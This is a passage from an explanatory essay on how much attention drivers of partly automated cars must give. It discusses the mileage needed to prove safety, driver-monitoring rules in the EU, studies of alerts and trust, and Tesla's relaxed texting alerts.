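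They have a point about inconsistently defined near misses, since a cautious company could report more of them than a careless one. But rescues should be much more common than crashes, so they are useful evidence while fleets are small. The department itself does not expect early deployments to produce enough data to support statistically significant conclusions about a numerical safety target. In the supervised-car example, five million miles would yield about 50 failures but probably no crashes.

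Separating the records also leaves fewer miles in each category. If those five million miles cover two features, three types of road and four software versions, an even split leaves only about 208,000 miles per category. Publishing every category separately would produce many meaningless differences. It would be better to keep the detailed records and combine them only when the features and conditions are similar enough. Deciding how many miles are enough to show that a system is safe is a further problem.

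An assessment limited to authorised vehicles could also miss some of their effects. If people who use self-driving cars became careless when supervising ordinary driver assistance, the resulting crashes would happen in vehicles that are not authorised, but they would still affect whether self-driving had made Britain's roads safer.

### Can separate reporting solve the problem?

Reporting each feature separately would solve much of the statistical problem. Analysts who knew which feature was on would no longer mistake a well-supervised car for one that is safe without supervision, and interventions and simulations would help them estimate what each supervisor contributed. But the same person uses all of these vehicles, and may carry the same habits from one to another even when their labels differ.

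She first has to know what each label means. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, surveyed 292 people about the engineers' six levels and several sets of plainer terms. People were best at telling the extremes apart with either wording. The team therefore proposed two categories, "driving" and "riding", until better education was available.

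This message would be clear to a supervising driver and to a passenger in a driverless taxi, but it fits a user-in-charge badly. Seppelt and colleagues would use "driving" for technology that expects a driver in the driver's seat, so the woman would count as driving while she lawfully watches a film. The survey also recruited people through university websites, so its respondents may have been more interested in the technology than most motorists.

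Even a driver who understands the categories can suffer mode confusion, as some of the Tesla drivers in Warwickshire did. Drivers have more chances to make this mistake in a car with several features. If a driver changes mode four times on each of 400 trips a year and gets it wrong once in every 100 changes, she will make 16 mistakes a year, and the dangerous ones are those where she stops supervising a car that still needs it.

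A log of the feature and her gaze would record such a mistake as inattention, without showing whether she had forgotten which feature was on or knew and looked away anyway. A clearer display might help with confusion but would do little about recklessness. Researchers could find out which it was by occasionally asking drivers which feature they think is running, as long as the question did not distract them or remind them to check.

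Trust can also carry over from one system to another. Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, asked people to fly a simulated aircraft while automated aids helped them monitor several gauges. When one aid was perfectly reliable and another was not, people treated the two much alike. In this experiment the poor aid reduced trust in the good one, but a good system could also lead people to trust a poor one too much.

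Similarity seems to affect how trust carries over from one task to another. In *Multi-task trust transfer for human–robot interaction*, Soh and colleagues (2020) found that seeing a household robot or a simulated self-driving car perform one task influenced people's trust in it more for similar tasks than for dissimilar ones. This is a reason to pay attention to vehicles that look alike. The five most recent robotaxi crashes that Fortune described all involved Tesla's Model Y, which is also a popular private car. A woman who takes 20 smooth robotaxi rides in a Model Y and then supervises her own might easily assume that hers is just as capable.

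Neither experiment tested robotaxi passengers, and the effect on them could be the opposite. A passenger whose taxi hesitates at every junction may supervise her own car more closely afterwards. Robotaxi customers may also be enthusiasts who trusted automation before their first ride. Researchers could separate these possibilities by tracking where car owners look while supervising, before and after a robotaxi service opens in their city, and comparing them with similar owners elsewhere.

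Safety claims could raise confidence even among people who have never ridden in a robotaxi. The senators' letter mentions a report that Tesla's finance chief had called a car using its supervised system ten times safer than one driven by a human. Drivers who hear this may relax, even though the safety record depends partly on drivers who stayed attentive. If the drivers in the earlier example caught 95% of failures instead of 99%, their crash rate would be five times as high with the same software.

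An individual's dependency on automation is just as hard to see in one vehicle's records. One respondent to the Department for Transport feared that automated vehicles could make people worse at driving, and wanted the government to monitor human driving standards over time. That would require tracking people across vehicles. A woman who covers 9,000 automated miles in three vehicles and 500 by hand may be badly out of practice, even if each vehicle's log looks unremarkable. Linking every log to a named person would be very intrusive, so it would be better to recruit volunteers to share their records and occasionally take a supervised drive without automation.

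## How could the attention demanded be reduced as evidence of safety builds up?

Before a regulator lets the woman on the motorway stop watching the road, somebody has to show that her car very rarely needs her to intervene. In the earlier illustration, watching stopped being worthwhile at one failure in 50 million miles. That figure was based on arbitrary numbers, but a real threshold would probably also require failures to be so rare that they are hard to count.

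### How many miles without a failure?

Suppose a car fails at random, p times per mile on average. Its chance of covering n miles without a failure is about exp(−pn), which is 5% when pn is 3. A car that fails more than 3/n times per mile would therefore have less than about a 5% chance of covering n miles without a failure. So after n miles without a failure, a regulator can put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*.

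To show that a car fails less than once in 50 million miles, its manufacturer needs about 150 million failure-free miles. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving itself for 10,000 miles a year, would cover them in 18 months. One failure would raise the requirement to about 237 million miles.

A car that is safe enough can easily fail this test. A car that fails once in 100 million miles on average is twice as safe as it needs to be, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 150 million miles without a failure. Even a car ten times as safe as required would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

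The number of miles needed also depends on what counts as a failure. PACTS (2022), a road-safety body that advises the British Parliament, suggested for debate that careful and competent drivers cause at most 43 of the 425 casualties per billion miles on Britain's roads. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 70 million casualty-free miles to show that its car causes fewer than 43 casualties per billion miles.

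Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles of driving are needed to compare the safety of fully autonomous cars with that of American drivers.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
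|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

They concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a car safe enough before it went on sale. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to reach 275 million miles and about 500 years to reach 11 billion. Fleets have since grown larger, and Waymo's 271 million driverless miles nearly match the 275 million, which was the smallest figure for deaths, although that figure applies only if no one is killed. But Waymo could collect those miles only by putting driverless cars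 on public roads.

Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended *adaptive regulation*, in which officials plan from the start to learn from pilot schemes, review the results on a schedule and change the requirements. A regulator could let supervisors pay less attention on a few roads, study what happened, and then extend or withdraw the permission.

### Why old miles lose their value

These calculations assume that nothing changes while the miles build up. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, calls this the best possible case, which makes it useful for exposing overoptimistic claims. Suppose a manufacturer has 150 million clean miles, spread evenly over ten software versions. If each update could have changed the failure rate, only the last 15 million miles are certain to apply to the current version. Those miles show only that it fails less than once in 5 million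 miles.

New roads and weather cause the same problem. If 1% of the 150 million miles were driven in fog, the manufacturer has 1.5 million failure-free miles in fog, enough to show a rate below one failure in 500,000 miles. Miles driven before an update can still provide some evidence, especially if the update changed only the parking feature. Engineers can also replay recorded journeys through the new software, though this cannot show how it would handle situations that no car has recorded.

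The post's writer and colleagues also reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to ask how much driving adds to engineers' existing confidence from design and testing. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car fails once in 50 million miles, and think it otherwise fails once in 5 million. Fifteen million clean miles would raise their confidence to about 99%. But if the alternative were one failure in 25 million miles, the same record would raise it only to about 92%. A modest number of miles can therefore rule out a bad car but does little to distinguish a good one from a slightly worse one.

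Crash records from supervised driving need careful interpretation because the driver prevents some crashes. If drivers catch 99% of failures, 150 million miles without a crash show only that the car fails less than once in 500,000 miles. The manufacturer also needs evidence of how people behave under a rule that lets them look away, because they will catch fewer failures.

### Relaxing by road and speed

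A regulator can first reduce the attention demanded in the conditions where the evidence of safety is strongest. Failures are likely to cluster on certain roads and in certain weather, so a manufacturer might prove its car safe in slow motorway traffic years before it could do so in towns. A low speed limit also reduces the harm from any failure the manufacturer missed, because a car at 130 kilometres an hour has about 4.7 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 60.

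The rules for eyes-off driving have developed roughly this way. S&P Global reports that UN Regulation 157 now covers speeds up to 130 kilometres an hour and automated lane changes, although each country has to adopt the change before drivers can use it. Mercedes raised the speed limit of its Drive Pilot system in Germany from 60 to 95 kilometres an hour.

PACTS proposed a similar progression for what a user-in-charge may do. The regulator would at first allow only the car's own entertainment and navigation screens, then reconsider as experience grew, which keeps each change small enough to reverse.

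The best trial evidence is limited. In the German motorway study, Drive Pilot stayed on for only 3.2 minutes at a time. At that rate, an hour of automated driving would involve about 19 changes of control. Letting drivers pay less attention only in the conditions where the car has proved safe therefore gives them less rest and more chances to forget which feature is on. It also works only if the car detects when it is leaving those conditions.

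### Cameras that watch the driver

A car could instead adjust its demands from moment to moment, requiring more attention where it matters most. Using a camera to track the driver's gaze, it might allow a long glance at the dashboard on an empty, straight road but sound an alert after a much shorter one when approaching roadworks. The driver would remain responsible throughout.

The European Union now requires a simpler version. Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans there must have a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). New models had needed one since 2024. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) sets how long a driver can look down, for example at her lap or a low screen, before the car must warn her. The limit is 3.5 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour or more, and six seconds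 at lower speeds down to 20. The system may add up to 1.5 seconds when conditions make it hard to track her eyes.

The car must show a visual warning and add a sound or vibration, which may grow stronger until the driver looks up. Manufacturers may adapt the warnings to the weather, the road and her behaviour. She can switch them off, but they come back on the next time she starts the car. WP.29's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) records that in March 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted a regulation based on the European rule.

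The basic limit of 3.5 seconds does not tighten as speed rises above 50 kilometres an hour, although a car covers about 49 metres in that time at 50 and 126 metres at 130. The system is also allowed to switch itself off while driver assistance is running, provided that the assistance has suitable monitoring of its own. A supervising driver's alerts may therefore come from a different system, which has to meet UN Regulation 171.

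A driver can also learn to stay just inside the limit. If she repeatedly reads for three seconds and looks up for one, she spends three-quarters of her time looking down, and a car built to the minimum standard might never warn her. In the *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 13 July 2023, the European Commission limited the rule to long visual distraction because the available products were immature. It planned to add requirements for intermittent and mental distraction by July 2027.

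### Do alerts restore attention?

Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the IIHS (2024) studied what people learn from such reminders. Fourteen people who had not used Tesla's Autopilot before each drove a Model 3 for about a month. Together they drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They responded to nearly all of them at the first stage, and the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64% after the first week.

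Despite this apparent success, the drivers were also learning how little they had to do. As the weeks passed, they looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each warning, and they let go of the wheel again sooner after the warning stopped. The reminders changed what drivers did with their hands but didn't reliably make them attentive.

Only 14 people took part, and their cars measured pressure on the steering wheel rather than where they were looking. A camera is harder to fool than a wheel sensor, which a driver can satisfy with a nudge. But a camera cannot detect whether a driver who is looking ahead is thinking about the road. In the Volvo test-track experiments, 28% of people hit the obstacle even though reminders kept their eyes on the road. A convincing trial would give similar drivers different alerts for several months and measure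 how soon they noticed hazards, as well as how often they looked down.

### False alarms and privacy

Frequent false alarms annoy drivers and may lead them to ignore real ones. Suppose a camera detects 95% of the minutes in which a driver is distracted and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A driver who is distracted for 20 minutes in every 1,000 will get about 19 correct warnings and ten false ones. A more careful driver, distracted for only two minutes in every 1,000, would get about two correct warnings and ten false ones, and so would have more reason to switch the system off despite needing it less.

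The European test may not show how often this happens. By default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows, though a manufacturer may choose a harder test. The rules require manufacturers to minimise false warnings under real driving conditions, but a bearded driver in sunglasses may learn how well his car does this only by using it.

Many people also dislike having a camera pointed at them. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* calls the camera the most contentious part of the new rules. The system must not identify the driver, and Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires it to delete its data immediately after processing and never share them with third parties.

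These are sensible protections, but they make it harder to relax the duty later, because a regulator could not use this system to find out whether drivers had been watching before a failure. Volunteers could consent to share records of their attention, but the sample would be less representative. If insurers or the police could get a camera's data, drivers might cover the lens, and the camera would then help neither safety nor research.

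### Tesla and the phone

In late 2025 Tesla appears to have relaxed its alerts for drivers who look at their phones, while keeping those drivers responsible for the car. Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, reports that Elon Musk told shareholders in November that the company would look closely at its safety statistics and expected to let people "text and drive essentially" within a month or two. When asked on 4 December whether the latest version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) allowed texting, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

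InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving* reports that the question came from a driver who had noticed they could look at a phone for an extended period, and it calls the meaning of "context" unclear. Musk's answer implies that the car allows longer glances in easy traffic, but he gave no time limit and did not explain which conditions count as easy. Rogelberg also notes that Tesla's Model Y manual still told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot, and that nearly every American state bans texting while driving.

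Musk's approach has some merit. A driver who gets repeated warnings on an empty road may be less attentive when traffic builds up, so warnings that take account of traffic could be more useful than a fixed timer. Some owners also remain cautious. A Texan impressed by the software told Sherman (2025), in *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?*, that he still watched the road and did not text.

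But Tesla's safety statistics came from cars whose drivers were supervising, with stricter alerts. Mueller told Rogelberg that letting drivers text would mean "all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore". Tesla would gain a more attractive product, while its drivers would keep the legal duty and other road users would bear much of the risk.

American regulators do not seem to have responded publicly to the change. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) went to Tesla the day before Musk's answer and concerned cars that broke traffic laws. In July 2026 a Swedish transport authority opposed Europe-wide approval of Tesla's supervised system, but its reported objection was that the car could exceed speed limits (The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety*).

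Pressure over inattention has come from Congress instead. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when drivers covered the camera or wore hats or sunglasses. He cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos cannot show how common this is, or whether the looser alerts contributed. NHTSA did act on alerts in 2023, when Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to make sure drivers using Autopilot paid attention.

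Tesla could have run a better test by giving the looser alerts to a randomly chosen group of cars with trained drivers, then comparing where the drivers looked and how many failures they missed with the results under the old alerts. If the car proved safe even when its drivers were texting, the company could apply for eyes-off status and take on the responsibility that goes with it.

### Showing the driver how sure the car is

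A display of the car's confidence would leave more of the decision about when to pay attention to the driver. A bar on the dashboard might stay full on a clear road and shrink as the lane markings faded, so that she could look up before she had to intervene. Her trust would then depend on how well the car could drive at that moment rather than on its average record.

In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested a display of the car's uncertainty with 59 people in a simulator. Those who saw the display trusted the car less than the others did and took control faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road. If the display is accurate, they should look away more, because they can save their attention for the moments that require it.

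A later simulator study by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), *Automation transparency*, also found safer takeovers, and drivers changed where they looked according to the level of uncertainty. But the visual display increased their workload and interfered with their other task. A driver who has to keep checking a gauge is still monitoring, just in a different way. A vibration in the seat might be easier to notice, but frequent vibrations would cause the same problems as other false alarms.

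The more serious weakness is that a car can report high confidence when it is wrong. NHTSA has been examining nine crashes in which Tesla's software did not quickly alert drivers when its cameras were failing to pick out hazards in fog and other poor conditions, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes. The cars did not have the kind of confidence display that researchers tested, but a display based on the same software would probably have looked reassuring.

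In the earlier illustration, suppose the car fails once in a million miles and the display signals doubt on 1% of miles, which include 80% of the failures. On the other 99%, the car fails about once in 5 million miles. The driver's best level of attention there falls from 0.78 to 0.46, so she still has to watch. The display would have to give timely warning of about 98% of failures before she could ignore the road whenever it was not signaling doubt.

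### Skipping the middle stage

A company can avoid partial attention by requiring full supervision until the car needs nobody at the wheel. TimesLIVE quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, as favouring driverless operation in conditions broad enough to be useful. He doubts that eyes-off systems are better, because the car must detect that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving for at least six seconds, and probably much longer, until she takes over.

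Waymo's record is the best evidence for this route, since its driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. But that record does not come from a trial that compared the route with gradual relaxation. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate and employs remote staff, and a private owner who wants her car to drive itself across the country can do neither.

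Carmakers disagree about whether the middle stage is worth building. BMW and Mercedes have been withdrawing their current eyes-off systems. According to S&P Global, the feature costs €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, on approved German motorways. Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025. Developing a motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion, according to a McKinsey survey cited by TimesLIVE, about twice as much as driver assistance that also works in cities.

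Other companies expect to do better. Ford plans to offer eyes-off driving on affordable electric models from 2028, and General Motors and Honda have announced plans too. Mercedes intends to return with an improved system in a few years. The withdrawals show that customers would not pay much for such limited features, but a cheaper system that covered most of a commute might sell well.

Driver assistance also appeals to manufacturers because the customer usually remains responsible. S&P Global treats the manufacturer as liable while an eyes-off system is driving, although TimesLIVE cites a law-journal article that describes the legal position as unclear. S&P Global expects advanced assistance to spread much faster than eyes-off driving between 2026 and 2030, so many more people may supervise capable cars on longer journeys.

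Driverless services also need human supervisors, because the cars have to be tested before anyone can remove the driver. During testing, an operator has to watch the road for hours in a car that hardly ever fails, as Rafaela Vasquez was supposed to do in Tempe. A company can at least train its operators, keep their shifts short, put two in each car and check the recordings, none of which a manufacturer can do for a commuter driving home.
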